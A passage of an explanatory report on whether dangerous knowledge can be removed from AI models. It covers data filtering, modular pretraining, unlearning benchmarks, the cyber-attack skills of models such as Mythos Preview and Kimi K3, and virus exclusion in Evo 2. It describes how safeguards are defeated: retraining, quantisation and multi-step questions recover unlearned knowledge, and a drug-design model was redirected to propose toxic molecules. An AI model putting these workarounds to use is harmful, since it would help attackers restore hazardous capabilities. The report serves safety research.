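The modules had a clear advantage over filtering when only half of the training data was labelled. Roland and colleagues found that, on the removed subjects, the filtered model performed as well as the baseline had 85% of the way through its training, while the modular model performed only as well as the baseline had at 60%. But by that point the baseline had already learned a lot about those subjects. This measure makes removal look much less effective than Rathi and Radford's does, because it compares the model with earlier stages of one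 training run rather than with a series of smaller models. Much of a model's skill at predicting physics papers also comes from ordinary English and other science, which deleting the physics module doesn't remove.

Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, describes the results as preliminary in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*. It has not used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. The method is attractive for open-weight models because a developer could delete the dangerous modules and publish the rest. But both the paper and Anthropic's article warn that some dangerous capabilities may overlap so much with useful ones that no method could separate them cleanly.

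### Unlearning and the damage it does to neighbouring knowledge

Unlearning is the least expensive approach and the only one that can be applied to an existing model. A widely used method called RMU trains the model a little further so that dangerous text produces nearly random activity inside the network, while the model processes other text much as before. Other methods train the model to predict the unwanted text badly.

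The results have been fragile. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* tested an unlearning method and found that a small amount of further training reversed most of its effect. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered supposedly forgotten facts more easily than direct questions, because the model could work out those facts from related knowledge it still had. According to *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026), existing methods also fail when someone compresses the model to four bits per parameter. People routinely do this to run models on cheaper hardware, so a user could undo the safeguard unintentionally.

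A model can also pass the usual tests of unlearning while losing a lot of useful knowledge. These tests check whether the model has lost the dangerous facts and can still answer general questions, but they rarely check harmless uses of the same knowledge. *ConceptGuard* (Kale and Harris, 2026) introduces a test that does. It has 2,583 pairs of harmful and harmless examples, covering 68 concepts with both good and bad uses, such as encryption and chemical synthesis. Cybersecurity is the most common concept, with 302 pairs.

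They first trained ordinary models on both halves of every pair, then applied four unlearning methods to the harmful halves. Another AI model scored the resulting answers for harmfulness and helpfulness. Separation is the helpfulness score minus the harmfulness score. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta:

| Version of the model | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Separation |
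| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on both halves, no unlearning | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 |
| Gradient ascent (trained to predict harmful text badly) | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| SimNPO (penalises harmful answers) | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| UNDIAL (shifts probability away from harmful words) | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| Trained on harmless halves plus refusals | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.43 |
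| Trained on harmless halves only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed most of the harm but lowered the model's helpfulness below 0.26, its score before it had seen any of the examples. RMU kept more of the benefit but also more of the harm. The model that had never seen the harmful examples was the safest and most helpful, with twice the separation of the best unlearning method. This fits the other evidence that not teaching a model something works better than removing it afterwards.

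RMU did improve with model size. In Kale and Harris's tests, its separation rose from 0.26 on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.53 on a 32-billion-parameter one. Part of that gain came from the larger model, which separated the two uses better even before they modified it (0.38, against 0.22 for the smaller model).

The benchmark has some weaknesses. One AI model wrote the harmful answers and a newer one wrote the harmless answers, so the unlearning methods may be responding partly to writing style. Kale and Harris left out inherently malicious subjects such as bioterrorism, so their concepts are probably more entangled with everyday knowledge than the most dangerous weapons knowledge is. They didn't test whether anyone could restore the knowledge the models had lost.

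Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, gives three reasons why offensive and defensive knowledge overlap. Attackers and defenders use the same technical vocabulary. The early layers of a network process offensive and defensive requests similarly, and their processing diverges mainly in later layers. A network also stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so changing one concept easily disturbs others.

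The paper's remedy is to find the directions that harmless questions use inside the network and block any weight change along them. If the orthonormal columns of a matrix V span those directions, the projection P = I − VVᵀ sends every vector in that space to zero. An unlearning step normally adds a change ΔW to the model's weights. Adding ΔW·P instead leaves the response to any harmless input h in that space unchanged, because ΔW·P·h = 0. In the layers that Ronchetti edited, 8% of the dimensions captured 95% of the activity from harmless questions, so most dimensions remained available for unlearning.

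Accuracy on matched harmless questions barely changed, staying at or above 99.6%. The effect on harmful uses varied widely between models. In one 4-billion-parameter model, compliance with harmful requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, but in another it fell only from 30.6% to 23.3%. With a variant of the method that needs no training, accuracy on dangerous cybersecurity questions fell from 41.1% to 39.1% in one model and from 38.4% to 31.5% in another. Protecting related harmless knowledge therefore seems feasible, but in some models the method removed very little of the harmful capability. Much of what harmful uses depend on may lie in the directions that the method protects.

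*PreUnlearn* (2026) tries to predict the damage from removing knowledge before anyone runs the procedure. It sorts the expected losses into those the developer wants, those in the same subject and those in unrelated subjects. This could at least let a developer find out in advance whether removing pathogen knowledge would harm the model's knowledge of ordinary microbiology.

*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) rejects removal. Its method instead adds a marker to hazardous sentences during further training, so that the model learns to recognise the material and refuse questions about it. The resulting models kept 93% of the baseline's score on a broad test of knowledge while suppressing dangerous answers. But the dangerous capability remains in the model, and training it to refuse offers little assurance once the weights are public.

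### What it takes to restore the knowledge

Several studies compared how much further training it took to bring an altered model back to the level of the baseline:

| Study | Model and subject removed | After unlearning | After filtering or localization |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million parameters, biology | 13 million tokens | 85 million (weak filter), 92 million (strict filter or localization) |
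| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion parameters, medicine | Set at 1 | 1.5 times as much (documents removed), 3 times (no learning from medical tokens), 13 times (tokens replaced) |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters, proxy for bioweapons knowledge | A few hundred steps or fewer, in earlier studies | Resistant for up to 10,000 steps (305 million tokens) |

Filtering was more durable than unlearning every time, but the advantage ranged from 1.5 times to well over ten, possibly because some filtering was more thorough. *Deep Ignorance* deliberately filtered too much, whereas Rathi and Radford's document filter probably left scattered medical passages in pages about other things.

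Their result also shows that the slowdown is a poor predictor of how much retraining recovery takes. Replacing medical tokens caused a 7,000-fold slowdown, yet the model needed only 13 times as much retraining to recover as a model treated with unlearning. Presumably it recovered quickly because it had already learned English and biology and only had to learn medicine.

The evidence on localization is more limited. Shilov and colleagues found it as durable as strict filtering. Roland and colleagues also found their modules about as resistant as filtering, but they tested them with only about half a million tokens of retraining, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*. They expect that someone with much more data or compute could partly restore the knowledge.

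Even the best of these results is small when measured by the cost of retraining. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill et al., 2026) estimates that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* took close to ten hours on a single advanced chip and cost about $50. This assumes that the person already has a suitable set of texts and knows how to train a model.

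Those assumptions probably hide most of the recovery cost. *Deep Ignorance* reports that making the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and suggests that collecting good retraining data could take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. A dangerous dataset might be harder to assemble than a harmless proxy, but nobody has measured this, and the paper says the relationship between the effort of building such a dataset and the results of training on it is poorly understood.

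How well filtering protects against misuse depends on who is trying to get around it, as with research reactors converted to 20% enriched fuel. Filtering stops a person who downloads a model and asks it for help. It is a much smaller obstacle to a group that already has experts and the relevant literature, although such a group also needs the model less.

Unlike reactor fuel, though, a retrained model is easy to copy. Once one person restores the removed knowledge and publishes the model, everyone else can get it with almost no effort. Removal from an open-weight model should therefore be judged by how hard the knowledge is to restore for the most capable person willing to share the result.

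### From stand-ins to real dangers

The largest model in the language experiments above that used filtering had 6.9 billion parameters, and it is unclear how well filtering works on larger models. Rathi and Radford and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* both found that the gap between filtered and unfiltered models grows with model size. But larger models also learn more from each example, so a few documents that slip past the filter might matter more. Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that filtering becomes more effective up to some model size and then less effective. They cite GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, as an early precedent because it learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

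Missing knowledge can also come back while the model is in use. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of scientific papers. Their filtered models answered poorly from memory but well when given the abstract. A model that can search the web, as many now can, may be able to find such a document. A second safeguard, which disrupts the model's internal activity when the dangerous subject comes up, stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts. But no combination of safeguards worked when someone both retrained the model and supplied the documents.

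This weakness matters less when a company keeps the model on its own servers. A model that has to look up a dangerous fact and reason about it produces more text that a monitoring system could catch than one that learned the fact in training. Rathi and Radford therefore think filtering would still be useful alongside other safeguards, even if very capable models could work around it.

A capable model might also rebuild the missing knowledge from what it still has. None of these studies tests this directly with a model that is good at long chains of reasoning. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* gives reason for concern because it found that indirect questions often recover more than direct ones, but its models had learned the facts and then supposedly lost them. A filtered model would have to derive facts it never saw. That is probably hard for experimental details that someone had to discover in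 a laboratory, and easier for anything that follows from textbook principles.

Kyle O'Brien, joint lead author of *Deep Ignorance*, writes on the forum LessWrong that he worries companies treat filtering as a robust solution. He expects that even aggressive filtering "won't hold up as model capabilities improve". In his view, the real goal is an open-weight model that can neither learn the dangerous material nor reason about it when someone supplies it, and no known technique achieves that.

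The most serious gap in the evidence concerns practical skills, because these experiments mostly measure whether a model can predict specialist text or pick the right answer from a list. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering works well for scientific facts, which are precise and come from a small share of the training documents, but less well for general tendencies such as rude language or a willingness to help with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge. A practical skill may resemble either. Growing a particular virus takes specific information that a filter could catch, whereas finding a flaw in a program depends largely on being good at reading programs.

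In the modular experiment, the cybersecurity module learned from research papers on cybersecurity, while the general part of the network trained on a large collection of ordinary code. Deleting the module made the model worse at predicting such papers, but it may have had little effect on the programming ability that an attacker would use. The experiment didn't test whether the model could carry out attacks. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as so closely intertwined that nobody yet knows whether filtering can limit one without limiting the other. It also identifies as an open question whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from training data in which every document is harmless. If they can, even a perfect filter for dangerous documents wouldn't prevent them.

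## Whether cyber defence can be had without the ability to attack

Some jobs in defending computers need much more attack skill than others. A program can watch a network for intruders without being able to break into one, but showing that a software flaw is dangerous takes most of what an attacker knows. A model that is useful for defence but poor at attack is therefore more realistic for detecting intruders than for showing that flaws are dangerous.

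### How much attack skill each defensive task contains

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working way of using it. Defenders deal with attacks and vulnerabilities in roughly five ways:

| Task | What the defender does | Attack skill it contains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | Looks for signs of a break-in in records of computer activity | Knowing what attacks look like |
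| Patching | Installs a fix, or writes one for a known flaw | None to install a fix, some understanding of the flaw to write one |
| Proving software correct | Shows mathematically that a program can't fail in certain ways | None if the program is sound, otherwise the skill of finding its flaws |
| Finding flaws | Searches code for mistakes that an attacker could use | Roughly the first half of an attack |
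| Demonstrating an exploit | Builds a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious | Nearly everything an attacker needs |

Monitoring and installing updates are the easiest defensive tasks to separate from attack, because recognising a break-in takes much less skill than committing one. Monitoring still requires some knowledge of attacks. A model would probably struggle to notice an intrusion if its developer had filtered every description of one out of its training data.

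Writing a patch takes more skill, because the programmer has to understand what goes wrong. The patch also shows anyone who reads it where the flaw was, so it can help attackers target computers that don't have it yet.

Proving software correct looks like the best candidate for advanced defensive work that contains no attack skill. It has also become much cheaper.

### Proofs for 123 software libraries

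Programmers usually look for flaws by testing. One common method, fuzzing, runs a program on huge numbers of random inputs to see whether any make it crash, but it can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Formal verification replaces the test with a mathematical proof that covers every input of a given kind. It used to be so laborious that few projects attempted it. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

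Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project in which the company and the start-up Theorem had Claude write such proofs for 123 open-source libraries, which are pieces of code that many programs share. They started from existing fuzz tests and turned each one into a general statement:

for every input *x* smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally when it runs on *x*

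"Normally" here means without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude proved statements of this kind for 239 tests in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the length of the proofs at about 180 million lines. Nobody has to read them or trust Claude, because a small, separate program called a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow.

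The finished proofs are among the most purely defensive kinds of security work. An attacker learns nothing useful from a proof that a library can't crash, except that they should look elsewhere.

The skill of producing the proofs is harder to separate from attack. If some input is unsafe, a failed attempt to prove that every input is safe will often lead towards it. OpenNET reports that Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a memory flaw in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus of the firm Runtime Verification describe a similar result. An Anthropic engineer asked Claude to restate some of the company's code in formal mathematics and got 16 proposed bug fixes. Tolmach and Klaus call the combination of AI and formal methods an excellent way of finding bugs.

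A good prover will usually be good at finding flaws, but it doesn't need to be good at exploiting them. Turning an input that crashes a program into one that gives an attacker control of it often takes much more work. A developer could in principle train a model to write proofs and repairs, then check that it was poor at building exploits. The project with Theorem doesn't test this, because Claude is a general model with many other skills. It does show that defenders can publish the results of advanced security work without releasing an attack tool, as long as somebody else has the model.

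Proofs also can't replace the other defensive tasks, so defenders will still have to search for flaws in the ordinary way. Claude's proofs assume a program that does one thing at a time on a simplified model of a computer, and OpenNET points out that they leave out problems with parallel processes and faulty hardware. Claude also failed to prove some of its targets. More fundamentally, a proof covers only what somebody thought to state, so a library proved never to crash may still accept a forged password. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the field but doesn't take "formally verified" as a reason for much confidence in a system, since verified systems can still have bugs.

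### Firefox and the step from flaw to exploit

Claude Mythos Preview did that search better than any earlier Claude model. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and offered it only to selected partners. Mozilla used it on its Firefox browser. Anthropic's *Defense at the pace threats now demand* says that Mozilla shipped an additional 271 fixes in its April release, more than 20 times its monthly average. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively".

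Mythos Preview was also much better at building exploits than Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. In a test on the part of Firefox that runs code from web pages, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and gained partial control in another 29 attempts, according to Artificial Intelligence Pulse (2026). In a second test, on about a thousand open-source projects, Mythos Preview took full control of ten fully patched programs, while the best result for Opus 4.6 was a single crash of moderate severity.

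Anthropic treats finding flaws and exploiting them as different skills. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026), Newton Cheng, Keane Lucas and colleagues at the company write that Mythos Preview could find complex vulnerabilities, but that they were most worried by its ability to turn these into exploits and link them into complete attacks. This suggests a possible line between models that find and repair flaws and models that build complete attacks.

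Mozilla's engineers could presumably have fixed most of the flaws if the model had only found them, without writing a full exploit for each, since a programmer who knows where a mistake is can usually correct it. But a working exploit helps engineers decide what to fix first, and deciding that has become a real problem. By 22 May 2026, Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Outside security firms had found time to review 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726.

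When thousands of flaws are waiting to be fixed, a working exploit is the most convincing evidence that one of them should be fixed first. Showing that the flaw crashes the program would often be enough, though, and a crash is much less useful to an attacker. Removing a model's ability to build full exploits would therefore probably make defence slower and less well targeted but preserve most of its value. It is unclear whether anyone can remove that ability from a model that is otherwise good at reading and writing code.

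### Does attack skill come from general ability?

Anthropic says it didn't train Mythos Preview specifically for security. According to Artificial Intelligence Pulse's summary, Anthropic attributes the model's security skills to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* (2026) describes dramatic gains in reasoning and coding as well as in security.

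The explanation is plausible. Finding a flaw means reading code closely and working out what happens in cases its author overlooked, which is also how programmers debug. Building an exploit means following a long plan, trying things and learning from failures, and a model that can complete a day's programming work without help has to do the same. If this is right, a developer can't avoid attack skill by leaving out training on hacking, because the skill developed without any such training.

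Other developers' models offer some support for the view that strong attack skills come with any sufficiently capable general model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was on a par with Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, so a second company had reached the same level by June. Sceptics use the same result to argue that Anthropic exaggerated Mythos' capabilities.

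Still, Anthropic's statement is hard to check because outsiders can't see the training data. A company may include a lot of security material in its general training code and text without meaning to teach a model to hack.

Test scores offer another way to look at the question. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published results for seven models from 2025, made by OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek. CAISI gave each model two hacking tests (CVE-Bench and Cybench), a test of repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) and several tests of knowledge, including MMLU-Pro. The correlations between the scores, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, are:

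| | Repairing software | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-Bench | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Cybench | 0.74 | 0.27 |

Across seven models, those that were better at repairing software were generally better at hacking (a correlation of 0.88), and this relationship was stronger than the one between general knowledge and hacking (0.74). With so few models, both figures are very rough. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about 0.4 to nearly 1, and the interval for the second reaches down to zero. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss was an exception to both patterns. It came second on Cybench, the hacking test, although it had the lowest score on MMLU-Pro, the general knowledge test, and was second to last at repairing software.

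Even a perfect correlation between models' programming and hacking scores wouldn't show that the two skills are inseparable. Developers have been making their models better at most things at once, so newer models would score higher on both tests even if the skills were unrelated, just as children's shoe sizes and reading scores both rise with age. To find out whether the skills can be separated, researchers have to change one and measure the effect on the other.

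### Kimi K3's uneven scores

Moonshot seems to have separated general ability from attack skill in one model, perhaps by accident. Its Kimi K3, released in July 2026, did well on general tests. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then jointly tested its attack skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

The institutes used two tests. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome, and records how far it gets towards a complete exploit. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The table combines the institutes' figures with the exact ExploitBench scores from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. GLM-5.2 had been the most capable open-weight model for such work in June.

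| | Most capable US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Vulnerabilities where the model gained full control | 20 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the simulated attack | 28.5 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 |

Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its refusal training didn't stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. But their simulated network was easier to attack than real ones, because it had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview in April, it found that the model couldn't reliably attack well-protected networks by itself, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits*.

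The Decoder suggests that one possible cause of the gap between Kimi K3 and the US models is distillation, training one model on another's answers. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of an Anthropic model. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attacks, so a collection of its models' answers would contain a lot of good programming and very little hacking. If this explanation is right, Kimi K3's training data was in effect filtered by accident, which produced a capable general model with weak attack skills. That would be encouraging for anyone who wants to develop general capability without attack skills.

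But the test results don't favour this explanation over simpler ones. Kimi K3 may just have been less capable than the best US models, in a way that long and difficult tasks bring out. Suppose that every step of the simulated attack has the same chance *q* of success, and that the attack ends at the first failure. The average number of steps completed is then

*q* + *q*² + … + *q*³² = *q*(1 − *q*³²) / (1 − *q*)

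An average of 28.5 steps corresponds to a *q* of about 99.3%, and an average of 17 steps to about 95.8%. These figures are only an illustration, because real models can retry and some steps are harder than others. Still, a model that is right nearly as often as its rivals on each step can fall far behind over a long attack, even if it knows as much about hacking as they do.

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by a company that tests AI models' attack skills, also suggests that open models lag behind closed ones. At the end of 2025 every publicly tested model scored zero on one of Irregular's tests, and closed models then began to make progress. Irregular sees Kimi K3 as advancing along the same path. It found the model much more reliable over long sessions than GLM-5.2, but in Irregular's vulnerability research tests Kimi K3 still didn't turn promising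 work into a proven security problem. AISI has estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months.

Part of the gap may come from how the institutes measured it. They switched off the US models' external safeguards to find the limit of what the models could do, so ordinary users would see a smaller gap. For technical reasons, the institutes could run only some of their usual tests on Kimi K3, so its overall rating for attack skill depends on ExploitBench alone.

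Kimi K3's uneven profile would be temporary if it comes from a delay, but might last longer if it comes from missing training data. Moonshot's next model provides some evidence on which explanation is right.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro as a natural experiment

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results. It was strong at programming, scoring 65.7% on a test of coding agents, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5.

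AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that Moonshot also reduced the model's ability to attack, after noticing that this ability rose steadily with more post-training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot traced the rise to security material scattered through its general training data and to security tasks among the model's training exercises. It removed both from the version it meant to publish and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

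Moonshot then tested the effect on recently disclosed vulnerabilities in real software such as the Linux kernel. For each task, the model received the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to gain full control. A version trained with the security material succeeded on 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version on 81%. Kimi K3 had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

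Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but it cancelled only 9.5 of the 57.5 percentage points gained since Kimi K3, or about a sixth. Percentage points understate changes near the top of a scale, so the odds (successes per failure) may be a fairer measure. They were about 0.5 for Kimi K3, 9.5 for the unfiltered version and 4.3 for the released one. On a logarithmic scale of the odds, the removal cancelled about a quarter of the gain.

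Most of the new attack skill seems to have come from general training in programming and long tasks, which would support Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview. It also seems less likely that a lack of examples held Kimi K3 back, because its successor caught up a great deal after Moonshot had deliberately removed such examples.

This evidence has limits. The comparison with Kimi K3 isn't controlled, since the new model had much more training of every kind. The comparison between the two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro is much closer to a controlled experiment, but Maier doesn't report whether they were otherwise identical, or whether Moonshot repeated the training to see how much scores vary by chance. The test is Moonshot's own, and outsiders can't check it.

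Moonshot removed security material only after Kimi K3's original training, so Kimi K3.1 Pro inherited whatever Kimi K3 had already learned about security. A developer who filtered from the beginning might achieve much more, as the filtering experiments on biology suggest. The drop of 9.5 points is therefore better evidence about removing security material late than about never including it.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns defence. Moonshot removed security-related data, which may well have included examples of finding and repairing flaws. Good general programming scores don't show whether the released model is worse at protecting software than an unfiltered version would have been, and Maier gives no figures for this. If the model lost defensive and offensive skill equally, the removal made it weaker at security without separating defence from attack. A better experiment would train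 two versions from the same starting point with the same amount of computing, replace the attack material in one with ordinary code, and have outsiders test both on defence and attack. It would also measure how much retraining is needed to restore the missing skill.

Kimi K3.1 Pro gains full control in four out of five tasks, so it has clearly kept its offensive capability, and Moonshot doesn't claim to have made it safe. Moonshot argues that an open-weight model shouldn't let attackers do more than they already can, and that Kimi K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It adds that open models help people who maintain old code that rarely gets a security review. The point about old code is fair, but in comparing its model with closed ones, Moonshot leaves out that a company can still restrict a closed model after release.

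### Who gains when both sides have the same tool

If models' abilities to find flaws and to exploit them mostly improve together, defenders and attackers will often use similar models. Which side gains then depends less on the models than on what each side must do with the results.

A computer is at risk from the day attackers have a working exploit until the day its owner installs the patch. AI can help defenders find the flaw first and write the patch sooner, but it can also help attackers produce an exploit sooner. People still have to check each finding, agree to a change, release it and install it on every machine, and those steps have not sped up nearly as much.

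AI has found flaws in open-source software faster than maintainers have fixed them. By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports of flaws found by Mythos Preview and had fixed 97 of them. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects and knew of 629 that had been patched. The proportion fixed had doubled to about 12%, but the number of reported flaws not yet fixed had risen from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. The later count also includes flaws found by other Claude models. Large companies have the same trouble. ProPublica's *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers meeting in mid-May as the company raced to repair its code.

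These figures probably make the situation look somewhat worse than it is, because a flaw that only the maintainer knows about does no harm until somebody else finds it. Such flaws become more dangerous when attackers can search for them with models of similar ability. According to daily.dev's summary of the Mythos Preview launch announcement, Anthropic argued that attackers might have the advantage during the transition but that defenders would benefit more in the long run.

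The long-run part is plausible, because a defender has to fix a flaw only once and can search new code before anyone else sees it. Proofs like those Claude wrote could permanently rule out whole classes of error. Firefox is close to ideal because one organisation finds the flaw, writes the patch and sends it to users' browsers automatically, but much of the world's software has no such organisation behind it.

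PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, is an example of the harder kind because the servers that use it belong to a huge number of separate owners. On 21 October 2026 OpenNET reported that details of critical flaws in PHP had been published, together with fixes. Each owner then had to install the fixes before attackers could turn the details into an exploit. Better models help attackers do this faster but do little for an owner who is slow to update. If both sides have equal tools, attackers are therefore likely to gain most against software of this kind, and defenders are likely to gain most where updates install automatically.

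## Narrow scientific models and general ones in biology and chemistry

Skill at cyberattacks seems to come largely with general programming ability. In biology and chemistry, developers can instead build a model for one scientific job, such as proposing drug molecules or analyzing DNA. Such a model can't coach a beginner through an experiment or plan an attack. But it may still be unsafe, because some useful scientific jobs require detailed information about what harms people.

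### A drug-discovery model that sought toxicity

The best-known warning came in 2022 from Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who worked with a model that normally designs drugs. Such a model proposes molecules, scores them, and uses the scores to propose better ones. The score rewards useful properties and penalises predicted toxicity. Urbina's team changed the score to reward toxicity. In under six hours, the model generated tens of thousands of candidates, according to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug research. The candidates included known chemical weapons and new structures that the software predicted would be even more toxic. The team published the result but withheld the operational details.

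Drug developers need toxicity prediction to discard dangerous candidates early, because laboratory and animal tests are slow and expensive. *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery* reports that some models for predicting heart problems score above 0.90 on independent tests, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

A model that can steer away from toxic molecules must contain some estimate of which molecules are toxic. If it gives each molecule a predicted toxicity score, a chemist can sort a list of molecules by score to find the safest or the most dangerous. A developer cannot remove the model's ability to identify dangerous molecules and keep its ability to identify safe ones, because both depend on the same scores. Removing the scores altogether would leave a model that proposes poisons without flagging them. As with uranium enrichment, the hazard is in the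 product itself.

The overlap need not be total, however. A drug company mostly needs to know whether a molecule is safe enough to be a medicine, and has little use for a ranking of the worst poisons. A model that only classified molecules as safe enough or not would be less useful for identifying the most toxic ones. A model trained only on the side effects of ordinary drugs would also be less useful for this, because it would have to extrapolate to much more toxic substances.

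Filtering a model's output is a weaker remedy. *HybridMolGen*, a recent drug-design model, could also generate toxic compounds, as its developers acknowledge, so they screen its results for predicted toxicity. But the screen depends on toxicity predictors, which contain some of the knowledge it is meant to keep from being misused. It also offers little protection once someone can run the model without it.

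The 2022 study showed how little effort it took to redirect a beneficial model, but it is often taken to show more. Nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the extreme toxicity of the new ones is only a prediction, and the chemical weapons the model reproduced were already known. An attacker would still have to obtain ingredients, make the substance and handle it without being poisoned or caught. Designs may not be the hardest part of a chemical weapon to obtain, just as the basic physics was never the hardest part of a nuclear one.

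### Leaving dangerous viruses out of biology models

Biology looks more promising for separation, because a developer can recognise much of the dangerous data by the organism it comes from. The leading example is Evo 2, which works like a language model but processes DNA instead of text. Its training data contained 9 trillion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, according to *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026). The Arc Institute, the research organisation that led the project, published the weights, code and training data, as it explained in *AI can now model and design the genetic code*.

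Evo 2's developers excluded from its training data viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. They kept bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. In a comparison, NVIDIA, which helped build Evo 2, lists the same exclusion for the earlier Evo model.

*Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (Black, Hanke and colleagues, 2025) quotes the developers of ESM3-open, an open-weight protein model, as saying that they removed sequences unique to viruses and everything on an official list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. They also removed the model's ability to follow prompts about viruses and toxins.

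The exclusion left Evo 2 with very little ability in the excluded area. Black and colleagues measured its perplexity, the exponential of the loss used in the language experiments. Perplexity can be read as the number of equally likely letters the model is choosing between, so guessing among DNA's four letters gives a perplexity of 4. Evo 2's median was 3.83 on a set of viruses that infect humans. The team had shortened the stretch of DNA that the model reads at once, which may have made this score slightly worse.

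A second measurement, from *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025), concerns function. It compares Evo 2's scores for mutations in human viruses with their effects measured in the laboratory. The average correlation was only 0.034.

Outside that area, Evo 2 kept a lot of useful ability. ScienceBlog reports that 16 bacteriophages designed with the model attacked their target bacteria and left unrelated strains unharmed. These were only about 5.6% of the designs, but none of the 16 viruses had existed before. Doctors might one day use such viruses against infections that resist antibiotics. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* reports that the original Evo also designed working genes, although it was trained only on DNA from bacteria, similar single-celled organisms and their viruses.

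The exclusion mainly hinders virology. Black and colleagues warn that limiting what these models can do with viruses may slow vaccine design, which matters most in a pandemic. Beneficial and harmful uses overlap here as closely as they do in toxicity prediction. A model that helps design an antibody to block a virus relies on knowledge of how proteins bind, and *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* points out that the same ability could be misused to make a virus more dangerous. Most of biology loses little from the exclusion, but the effect on virology, the field closest to the hazard, is unknown because neither Black's team nor Wei's measured how much vaccine research loses.

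### How durable the exclusion was

Both teams then gave Evo 2 further training on viruses that infect humans, to find out how much of the missing ability came back.

Wei and colleagues found that the answer depended on how closely the viruses were related. After training on some members of a group, the model soon predicted a close relative it had never seen about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. Its predictions for more distant relatives improved partially in one experiment and hardly at all in another. Leaving out a short list of named pathogens would therefore achieve little, because a model can learn much the same things from their relatives. Leaving out a broad group, as Evo 2's developers did, is more durable.

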